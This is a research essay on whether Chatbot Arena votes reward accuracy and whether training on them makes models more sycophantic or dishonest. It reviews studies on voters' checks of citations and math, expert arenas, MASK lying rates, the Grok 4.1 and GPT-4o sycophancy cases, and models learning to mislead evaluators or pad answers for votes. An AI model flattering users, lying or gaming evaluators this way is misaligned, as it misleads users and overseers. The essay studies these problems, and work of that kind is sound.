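Miroyan and colleagues ran a smaller check on Search Arena, the site's web-search section. Three expert annotators judged 100 battles and agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, leaving out ties. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 77%. That is enough to show that the voters were not choosing at random, which was the purpose of the check. It doesn't show how many of the disagreements were voters' mistakes, because the researchers didn't report how often the experts agreed with each other, and only the person who asked knew exactly what they wanted. Surge AI's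 audit found 52% disagreement, compared with 32% here, but it may have counted ties differently.

### Citations nobody opens

Search Arena also allows a more specific test of whether voters check facts. Its models cite web pages, which voters can open to check the claims. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into separate claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. They then estimated how supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations affected the vote.

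Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Some irrelevant citations pointed to loosely related sources, and others accompanied claims that differed subtly from the source. Voters seem to have treated a citation as a sign of reliability without opening it.

The study is correlational, so answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse with voters, perhaps because its articles are long and general, or were out of date for questions about the news.

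Another Search Arena experiment reflects better on the voters. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well over 544 battles, 45% of which were ties. But on simple factual questions, voters clearly preferred the version that could search. Its answers tended to contain more precise dates, names and figures. Voters may have known some of these to be right, or may just have found precision convincing.

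### Mathematics battles

Jung and colleagues compared votes with whether the answers were correct. They used GPT-5.2 to find the 2,773 prompts with a definite answer among the 8,035 mathematics prompts in Arena's 140K dataset. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then graded the responses, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles on which both models gave the same grades.

In 23% of these battles, one answer was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right one 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties, so the share of votes for the wrong answer may be lower. Voters' mistakes involved complicated formulas and precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Anyone with a calculator could check these, so the voters were probably able to.

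In another 67% of battles, both answers were right, and voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. They did so even more often, in 79% of battles, when the prompt was only a greeting. A preference between two correct answers can be perfectly reasonable, because one may explain the method better. For a developer, though, it changes what the votes teach:

| Type of vote | Approximate number |
| --- | --- |
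| Right answer over wrong answer | 365 |
| Wrong answer over right answer, or a tie | 128 |
| One right answer over another | 804 |

In these battles, voters preferred one correct answer to another more than twice as often as they preferred a correct answer to a wrong one. A reward model trained on their votes would therefore learn mostly about how mathematical answers are presented.

Voters differed in the presentation they preferred. When both answers were right, GPT-5.2 classified 50% of the winners as concise and 48% as elaborate. Accuracy still had some effect on how models ranked. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall by votes but first in mathematics, where it was fourth for accuracy.

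### The price of a mistake

Mathematics is an unusually clear case, because most answers on Arena are neither wholly right nor wholly wrong. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (November 2026) estimated how much accuracy affected votes across all kinds of English prompts. They used 115,396 battles from the 2024 and 2025 releases, and an AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. Their estimate holds constant which model wrote the answer and thirteen other features, including length, lists, tables, emoji and how confident the wording was.

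Before these adjustments, the more accurate answer won 58% of the battles in which the scores differed. In the adjusted estimates, how much an error lowers an answer's chance of winning depends heavily on how bad the error is. These estimates are in logits, and the function σ from the reward-model loss converts a difference in logits into a win rate.

| Score of the less accurate answer | Loss against a perfect 10, in logits | How often the perfect answer wins |
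| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

These win rates are for a voter with average tastes who does not reject both answers. The judge's instructions reserve scores of 6 or 7 for an answer with a minor error or an unsupported claim, and 0 or 1 for one that is fundamentally wrong or made up. On this scale, voters penalize bad answers but mostly overlook small errors. A perfect answer beats one with a minor error only 57% of the time, while an answer scored 7 wins 73% of the time against one scored 3.

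Length can make up for a small error. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains 0.39 logits. If it scores 7 for accuracy and its rival scores 10, it loses 0.29 logits, which leaves it a net advantage of 0.10 logits and a win rate of about 52.5%.

One standard deviation is a large difference in length, however. Fradkin and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale, and the answers ranged from 81 tokens at the tenth percentile to 1,700 at the ninetieth. If the logarithms are roughly normally distributed, an answer one standard deviation longer has about 3.3 times as many tokens. By the same calculation, an answer scored 7 has to be about 2.4 times as long as a perfect one to do equally well in the votes. An answer scored 4 has to be 10 times as long, and one scored 3 more than 50 times, which is far longer than a developer would try. A developer who trains on votes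 can therefore get more votes by padding answers that are nearly right, but not nonsensical ones.

If two answers have the same accuracy score and one is three times as long, the longer one may well contain more true and useful information. The estimates can't separate the effect of that extra information from a preference for length itself.

### Voters who ignore accuracy

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, the model fits the data equally well and has 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. A version that sorts users into three groups fits better than either. In it, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it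 more than five times the average. If that version is right, a small minority of voters supplies most of the information about accuracy.

The data also don't support a claim about "users", because the researchers treated every battle as independent and did not link votes by the same person. A programmer who checks one answer carefully and later votes for a joke would count as two people with different tastes. It would be safer to describe the result as the share of votes in which accuracy made no difference.

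When people describe what they want from AI, they mention truthfulness more often than any other value. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the instructions, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter. Respondents meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

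This is hard to reconcile with a perfect answer winning only 57% of the time, unless voters often miss errors. Someone can care a great deal about accuracy and still vote for a false answer that looks true, so we can't tell from the votes whether voters missed an error or didn't care about it. The distinction matters because a link to the right answer might help voters who miss errors, but it wouldn't change the votes of those who don't care.

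### Errors by the AI judges

The mathematics study and the general accuracy study both rely on AI models to decide what is true. In the mathematics study, random marking errors would make voters look worse than they are. If the AI models had swapped the right and wrong answers in 5% of the battles, a measured rate of 74% would mean that voters actually chose the right answer about 77% of the time. But the study also dropped 630 battles, more than a fifth of the total, because the two AI models didn't agree on them. Those were probably the hardest to mark, and voters may have done worse on them.

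Fradkin and colleagues checked their judge, GLM 5.2, by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore the answers in 1,400 battles. When the researchers grouped the scores into low, middle and high, the two judges agreed on an estimated 81% of answers. Claude agreed with 91% of GLM 5.2's high scores but only 46% of its middle scores. The judges disagreed more often in battles with long prompts or long answers.

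Random errors in the accuracy scores make accuracy seem less important to voters than it is. Length has no such error because a computer can count it exactly. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.76. If their errors were independent and of similar size, the true effect of accuracy would be roughly 1/0.76 times the estimate. The loss for an answer scored 7 would then rise from 0.29 to about 0.38 logits, almost exactly the gain from an extra standard deviation of length. So the longer, less accurate answer in the worked example may have no advantage. This correction is rough because the sample contained extra battles that were hard to score, but it shows that the 52.5% figure can't support a strong conclusion.

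The correction also assumes that the AI judges do not make the same mistakes, which *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt. Researchers who had written AI papers compared literature reviews on topics within their expertise, and AI judges compared the same reviews. On overall usefulness, two AI judges agreed with each other 75% of the time, but one of them, a Qwen model, agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. The experts ranked human-written reviews first, while the Qwen judge ranked them eighth of ten and put GPT-5.2's first.

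A second AI judge therefore does little to protect against preferences that AI judges share. The problem is probably smaller for arithmetic than for essay structure, but GLM 5.2 had to score answers to every kind of prompt, including creative ones with no facts to check. It scored those answers on consistency and on whether they followed the instructions.

### Arenas for experts

If casual voters overlook errors, one remedy is to let only experts vote. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for medicine. Between March and November 2025, 357 clinicians asked their own questions, compared two unlabelled answers and cast 1,571 votes. The site verified the credentials of clinicians in the United States. The mean time per comparison was two and a half minutes, and the median was 55 seconds.

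Only 153 of the votes came with a written reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Comments on accuracy could be very specific. For example, one clinician noticed that a model had invented a feature in an image of brain tissue. When two answers are both accurate, a clinician has to give some other reason for preferring one, so these counts don't show that clinicians value detail above accuracy.

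Formatting influenced clinicians too. They significantly favoured answers with more bold text and disfavoured those with more lists. The answers they preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length had no significant effect once the researchers allowed for other features of style. Wu and colleagues warn that the votes record preferences, not clinical correctness, so a persuasive wrong answer could still do too well. They did not ask patients to judge the same answers, so the size of the gap between clinicians and the public is unknown.

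*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) went further in controlling what experts see, by converting both answers to plain text before showing them. Researchers ask the questions, which are about the scientific literature, and had cast 20,832 votes by January 2026. They picked a winner in 89% of comparisons, compared with 72.5% for voters in Arena's 140K dataset. The best AI judge matched the researchers' choices only 65.1% of the time. The judge may miss things that experts see, or many scientific questions may have more than one good answer.

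How often experts agree depends on what they are judging. In the study of literature reviews, two experts agreed 86% of the time on which review was more useful overall, but only 56% of the time on which one supported its claims better. The sample was probably small, since all the published rates are multiples of 1/36. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat one expert's choice as the truth, especially on whether a text supports its claims, where experts might seem most reliable.

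People with a practical stake in the answer don't always put correctness first either. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let people upload their own data and compare two complete analyses of it. Voters gave reasons for 1,751 votes, citing completeness in 61% of them and accuracy in 49%. Reports with more figures and tables did better even after adjustment for which models wrote them.

The researchers also had three AI judges assess 500 of the comparisons. In 37 of these, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Human voters chose the more correct report in only 15 of the 37 (40.5%), while the AI judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. With so few comparisons, the voters could still be evenly split. The AI judges also had an advantage, because they had decided which report was more correct. The result is a good reason to have statisticians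 grade a few hundred such reports, but it is not yet evidence that users prefer charts to correctness.

### Trained writers and ordinary readers

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts and lay readers judged the same creative writing, choosing between passages by writers with a master's degree in fine arts and AI imitations of well-known authors. Some of the AI passages came from models given only instructions and examples, and others from models fine-tuned on an author's books. The table shows how often each group of judges preferred the human passage.

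| Question and type of AI text | Trained writers | Lay readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better writing, AI with instructions only | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned AI | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closer to the author's style, AI with instructions only | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 18.9% | 20.0% |

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that trained writers overwhelmingly rejected AI text produced without fine-tuning, while lay readers slightly preferred it to human writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, and the difference between them on writing quality shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7. The paper suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language that the trained writers had used to tell the texts apart. One expert reader complained that an AI passage had "overwrought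 language and imagery" and kept explaining what it had just shown.

The gap between experts and casual judges therefore depends on the models as well as the judges, and it is wider when a text has faults that only trained readers mind. Training a writing model on lay readers' votes would not have removed the ornate language, because those readers did not hold it against the AI.

A trained writer's preference in fiction is mostly evidence of taste, whereas an expert's preference in medicine is partly evidence about what will happen to the patient. Experienced taste may still predict what other readers will come to think. But most people who ask a chatbot for a story are not trained writers, and a defender of crowd votes can argue that the story should please the person who asked for it.

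### Errors that average out

Whether voters' mistakes matter for training depends on whether different voters make the same ones. Voters chose the right answer in 74% of the mathematics battles. If each voter independently had a 74% chance of getting any battle right, the majority vote of five people would be right 89% of the time, and that of 25 people more than 99% of the time. If instead all voters got the same 74% of battles right and the other 26% wrong, adding voters would not improve accuracy.

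To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know how often two casual voters agree about the same pair of answers. Let p be the probability that a casual voter chooses the right answer in a particular battle, and p̄ its average over all battles. If the voters choose independently and must name a winner, their rate of agreement is

agreement = p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 · Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p from battle to battle. With p̄ at 0.74, two voters would agree 61.5% of the time if every battle were equally hard, and 100% of the time if they shared all their mistakes. Arena collects a single vote on each battle, so its public data can't supply this figure.

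A reward model in effect averages votes, because it learns from thousands of similar battles. If some voters choose at random, the better kind of answer wins by a smaller margin but still wins. This is why Aouad and colleagues could reverse a third of their labels at random without changing the pattern of their results. Votes on greetings are probably harmless for the same reason, unless voters consistently favor more effusive replies.

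Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji, so the votes for and against largely offset each other, and the average user favours an answer with emoji by only 0.10 logits. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, so votes on length offset each other much less. A reward model trained on these votes would therefore learn a great deal about length but little about emoji.

More votes make a shared bias easier to learn. Suppose voters really do prefer the longer answer with a minor error to the perfect one 52.5% of the time. A hundred votes would hardly distinguish this from a tie, but 10,000 would reduce the margin of error to about one percentage point, and the reward model could reliably learn to prefer the answer with the error. The same could happen with irrelevant citations, since voters as a group reward them almost as much as supporting ones.

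### Tests for each subject

Researchers could measure shared mistakes by showing the same pairs of answers to ten or twenty casual voters. They should also edit some of the answers, either inserting an error without changing the length and layout or adding length without adding errors. Existing studies have had to use statistics to separate accuracy from style, but with edited answers the researchers would know exactly what had changed.

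In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a set of software tests could replace the AI judges. About 300 pairs with one right and one wrong answer would be enough to estimate how often voters pick the right one to within 5 points. For web search, people would have to open the cited pages to check them, and a study could show some voters the relevant passage beside each claim. If those voters stopped rewarding irrelevant citations, the other voters had failed to check them; otherwise, voters like citations even when they are irrelevant.

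A study of medical answers should use questions from both patients and clinicians. Both groups should judge the same answers quickly, and a separate panel of clinicians should then establish the facts with all the time and references it needs. Comparing the clinicians' quick judgments with the panel's findings would show how much of the voters' error comes from haste, which affects experts too, and how much from a lack of medical knowledge.

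No panel can settle as fact whether a short story is good, but researchers could test whether trained writers notice flaws that would eventually bother other readers too. They could give lay readers fifty stories by the same model over several weeks and ask their preferences at the start and end. If the readers grow tired of the ornate style, one vote on one story is a poor guide to what they want from a model they use every day. If they still like it after fifty stories, the trained writers are a minority with a different taste.

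## Do models shaped by votes become less honest?

Voters can reward only what they notice, so an answer that looks correct and reads pleasantly can win a battle even if it is wrong. In the mathematics battles, voters missed errors they could have caught with a calculator. A model trained on such votes may learn to seem right more often without becoming more accurate. It may also learn to tell users what they already believe. But voters do punish the errors they see, which should make a model more truthful, so the outcome depends on which tendency is stronger.

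### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with probability q and corrects the user otherwise. The best solution to the reinforcement learning problem multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(r/λ) and then rescales, so after training the model agrees with probability

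q′ = q · A / (q · A + (1 − q) · C)

where A is the average of e^(r/λ) over the agreeing answers and C is the same average over the correcting ones. Sycophancy rises whenever A is larger than C.

A small bias among voters can therefore make a large difference. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model will score it about 0.2 higher. With λ at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and a model that used to agree with 20% of false beliefs would agree with 65% of them. If voters chose the correcting answer 55% of the time, the rate would fall from 20% to about 3%. (This gives every agreeing answer one reward and every correcting answer another, and real training stops short of the best solution.)

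Training on votes can make a model less sycophantic even when voters prefer the agreeing answer in most battles. When training changes the model only slightly, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. If that answer wins 55% of the votes in nine kinds of battle out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 2.9, or about −0.1. Sycophancy then falls, because the strong preference against agreement in the tenth kind outweighs the mild preference for it in the other nine.

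Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the corrections a higher average score on most questions, but favoured the agreeing answers on roughly 30% to 40%. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

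Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because someone whose prompt contains a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. They have not tested this, but Arena's voters do judge answers to their own prompts. If the conjecture is right, askers would be better than other people at judging whether an answer suits them, but worse at judging whether it should have contradicted them.

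### Lies, errors and sycophancy

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives an example from a sycophancy test that Anthropic researchers published in 2023. A user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and adds that they think it is nitrogen but aren't sure. The right answer is hydrogen. A model that has learned the wrong formula and replies "nitrogen" makes an error, but it does not lie. A model that would normally answer "hydrogen", and switches to "nitrogen" because the user suggested it, is sycophantic and also contradicts what it treats as true.

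To measure lying, researchers often use MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. They first give the model a reason to lie, then ask about the same matter separately to find out what it treats as true. They count a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and its first answer explicitly contradicts them. A model that gives the same wrong answers both times can therefore get a perfect score for honesty.

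Researchers measure factual error by splitting answers into separate claims and counting the false ones. To test for sycophancy, they may suggest a wrong answer and check whether the model goes along with it. They may also describe a personal conflict in which other people have judged the user to be at fault, and check whether the model takes the user's side anyway. A change in training can improve one of these measures and worsen another.

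### Grok 4.1

The closest public before-and-after case for a commercial model is Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. In blind comparisons on its own services, users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time. Grok 4.1's predecessor, Grok 4, ranked 33rd on Arena. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering ranked first with 1483 points, and the version that answers directly ranked second with 1465.

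The safety tests in the model card moved the other way:

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, thinking | Grok 4.1, non-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonesty rate on MASK | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| Sycophancy rate | 7% | 19% | 23% |

The rise in sycophancy is large, but the rise in lying is less certain. With 1,000 questions, each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 6-point increase in lying is probably real, but the 3-point increase could be chance. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggested that the push for emotional intelligence may have made the model more eager to please.

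xAI nevertheless writes in the card that honesty training made Grok 4.1 lie less often, and makes a similar claim about sycophancy. The text and the table can both be right if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with a version that had not had this training, but the card gives no figures for such a version. If that is what xAI meant, the rest of the training must have raised both rates by more than the table shows.

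xAI also reported fewer hallucinations, meaning invented or false claims, in answers to people looking for information. There it compared the non-thinking version with a different model, Grok 4 Fast, and gave both access to web search. So the improvement in accuracy and the rise in sycophancy have different starting points, though nothing prevents both from being true.

It's much harder to blame arena votes. The card lists human feedback, automatic correctness checks and AI graders as sources of reward, but doesn't mention Arena. The announcement emphasises the use of AI models as reward models for style and personality. Many other things also changed between the two models. xAI ran the tests with its production system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and a change to that prompt could have contributed.

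An AI grader can encourage sycophancy on its own. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers to users that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided awkward corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on prompts from Arena and another dataset, with an AI grader supplying the reward.

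After 1,000 steps, the model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average when the grader emphasised one of the 20 chosen values, 37.9% with a neutral grader, and 36.9% when the grader emphasised the opposite of the value. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble; among values they drew at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The 2-point increase over the neutral grader is also much smaller than the increase in Grok 4.1. The experiment therefore makes xAI's graders a plausible but unproven cause of that increase.

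Some evidence from later models suggests that a model can rank high without being very sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages in which invented users made false, disputed or unverifiable claims. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end. A later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, led Arena in September 2026. The test did not include Fable 5, so Anthropic's models may have become more sycophantic before reaching first place.

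### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that it had trained partly on users' approval. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

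In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the model had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with newer data and changes to memory, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

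Unlike arena voters, people who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT are rating one answer on its own, from a product they chose to use. In an arena battle, seeing a plainer answer alongside a flattering one might make the flattery easier to spot, or it might make the plainer answer seem cold. The case shows that users' approval can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't show that Arena's votes would have the same effect.

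It is more directly relevant to choosing a variant by its score. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used the model. These results were good. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the user results. A developer who picks the variant with the highest Arena score could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and committed to holding back models over such concerns even when users like them.

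### Ten models and their own votes

In the autumn of 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues (*RSI Arena*, 2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same unfinished NVIDIA model into an assistant. Visitors to a purpose-built arena then compared the ten assistants blind. Each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, along with the votes, and had three more days to improve it. The researchers ran MASK before and after those three days, which makes the experiment the closest available test of whether training on arena votes affects lying.

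Honesty rose in six models and fell slightly in four. The agents used the votes in different ways, and grouping the models accordingly gives these averages:

| What the agent did with the votes | Models | Average change in honesty on MASK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 4 | +1.0 points |
| Fine-tuned on answers built from the preferred ones | 4 | +1.6 points |
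| Fine-tuned on answers the agent had rewritten | 1 | +3.7 points |
| Did not train on the battles | 1 | +16.3 points |

The model in the last row, which gained 16 points, often no longer answered in the format that several tests required. Some of its gain may have come from muddled answers, since incoherence can raise a MASK score. The unfinished NVIDIA model had the highest MASK score of all, 83.6, because it seldom answered coherently enough to lie. The scores of the eight models in the first two rows changed by −2.1 to +5.4 points, and chance alone could easily move a score by 2 or 3.

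There is also no sign that models became more popular by becoming less honest. After adjustment for style, the two models that gained most in the votes, by 172 and 98 points relative to a fixed reference model, lost 1.9 and 1.2 points of honesty. The model with the third-largest gain in the votes was the one whose honesty rose by 16 points. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the changes in votes and honesty is about −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

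This is mildly reassuring about lying, but a few hundred battles is very few compared with the millions of votes on Arena. The agents also had extra time and used other data, and the researchers note that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of human feedback. None of their 20 benchmarks measures sycophancy. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write more, so it may have found an easier way to win votes than flattery.

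### What Arena's voters reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined whether Chatbot Arena voters prefer answers that agree with them. From a sample of battles, they kept the 12,759 in which the user made a claim, and had an AI model rate how far each answer agreed with it. The winning answer agreed more than the losing one in 28.4% of these battles, equally in 51.8% and less in 19.8%. When the two answers differed in how far they agreed, voters picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time.

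Agreement is often right, so the researchers also judged whether agreement with the claims was warranted. They compared Arena with HH-RLHF, a set of choices by paid crowdworkers at Anthropic, and Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons the more agreeable answer won minus the share the less agreeable one won.

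| Type of claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since it also appears when users are right. The last row is more worrying. When Arena's users defended a moral or interpersonal position that the AI model judged invalid, they preferred answers that supported it, while the people in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that didn't. Someone who writes to a chatbot about a quarrel is usually a party to it, which fits the conjecture that the person who asks shouldn't also judge the answers. The preference also grew with the seriousness of the claim's consequences, from 7.8 points at low stakes to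 16.3 at high stakes.

The 23.4 figure may rest on few battles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported only categories with more than 100 examples, and with 100 examples the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The more agreeable answer may also have been longer, clearer or better in some other way. On a stricter measure that counts only inappropriate agreement, the winning answers were only slightly worse than the losing ones. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, did not train a model on the votes.

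### Training for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes training models to win approval from an audience of AI models rather than people. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

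The prompts told the models to stay truthful. Another AI model then compared their texts with the source material and flagged false or misleading ones. With the second method, the share it flagged changed as follows:

| Type of problem | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
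| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The abstract reports the bottom-left result as "188.6% more disinformation", which sounds larger than a rise of 3 percentage points. With 1,024 test items for each task, it is the only increase in the table that is clearly larger than chance would produce. Llama's posts became more accurate, even though readers also liked them more. Most of the other results point towards less truthful writing, so there may well be a general effect, but it is small and depends on the model.

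In 925 comparisons, people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original ones 56.2% of the time. This supports part of the study's design, because pleasing simulated readers helped to please real ones. But sales pitches are meant to persuade, while people who ask questions on Arena mostly want help. The study also counts invented details, which aren't necessarily lies. In one post, the Qwen or Llama model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 where the article had at least 78, and nobody tested whether the model treated the lower number as true.

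### How users rate agreeable models

People do seem to like it when a model agrees with them in conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

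Later user studies suggest that this liking has a limit. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing them to change their answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

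The researchers then assigned 200 people to discuss political questions with one of the versions, and 198 others to get feedback from one on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the baseline. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the baseline. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

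These results are consistent if ordinary models already agree with people about as much as people want. The baseline sided with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one test. Training on approval would then make it hard for a developer to reduce sycophancy, but would give little reason to increase it. Participants may also have disliked the accurate version's manner, since it was instructed to point out flaws in the user's reasoning. Each participant used only one version, whereas an arena voter sees two answers side by side and might react to smaller differences.

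Earlier work had already found that people do not always prefer more truthful answers. Shapira and colleagues recount a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjustment for truthfulness and other qualities. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model was rewarded only for being correct. Its answers became more accurate, but human evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators marked themselves as unsure. The researchers concluded that their usual, imperfect reward had taught models to persuade people even when the models were wrong.

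### Sycophancy before the votes arrive

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute the common view that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models after every stage of training, which few developers make possible. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. The next table shows how many points preference training added or removed.

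| Model | Abandons a correct answer under pressure | Agrees with the user's opinions | Social sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |

Four scores rose, by an average of 4.2 points, and four fell. The largest increase after fine-tuning was in OLMo's agreement with users' opinions, which rose by 11.7 points in the model's last training stage. In that stage, the developers rewarded OLMo for answers that a program could check, not for answers that people preferred.

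The study makes it unwise to assume that a sycophantic model became sycophantic because of votes, but it does not rule votes out as a cause. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models that had gone through preference training, so people's liking for agreement may have influenced the models indirectly. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers also resembled sycophantic writing more than the rejected ones did, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. The study did not test the effect of arena votes separately from other preferences.

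### The same battles with two sets of labels

The RSI Arena result deserves the most weight on lying because it is the only one that compares models before and after training on arena votes. The most direct evidence on sycophancy is the audit of Arena's votes, followed by GPT-4o, where the approval came from real users but through a different button. Grok 4.1's numbers are striking, but they carry less weight because nobody outside xAI knows whether votes played any part. The simulated audiences are the least direct evidence. Based on this evidence, a developer who trains hard on raw votes and does nothing to counter sycophancy will probably get a somewhat more sycophantic model, especially in advice about personal conflicts. It is unclear whether such a model would also lie more.

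A direct test would start with about 5,000 arena battles in which the user states a belief or defends something they did. Experts would judge the same pairs of answers without seeing the votes and with time to check the facts. This would take them 250 to 420 hours at three to five minutes per battle, the pace of the Berkeley students in 2024. Ordinary users who had not written the prompts would also vote on the pairs.

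The researchers would then train copies of one base model on the same pairs, changing only whose choices counted. They would give the base model and every copy the same tests of lying, sycophancy and factual error. If the copy trained on the askers' votes became more sycophantic than the one trained on strangers' votes, that would confirm Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. If both became more sycophantic than the copy trained on experts' choices, the cause would be something casual voters share.

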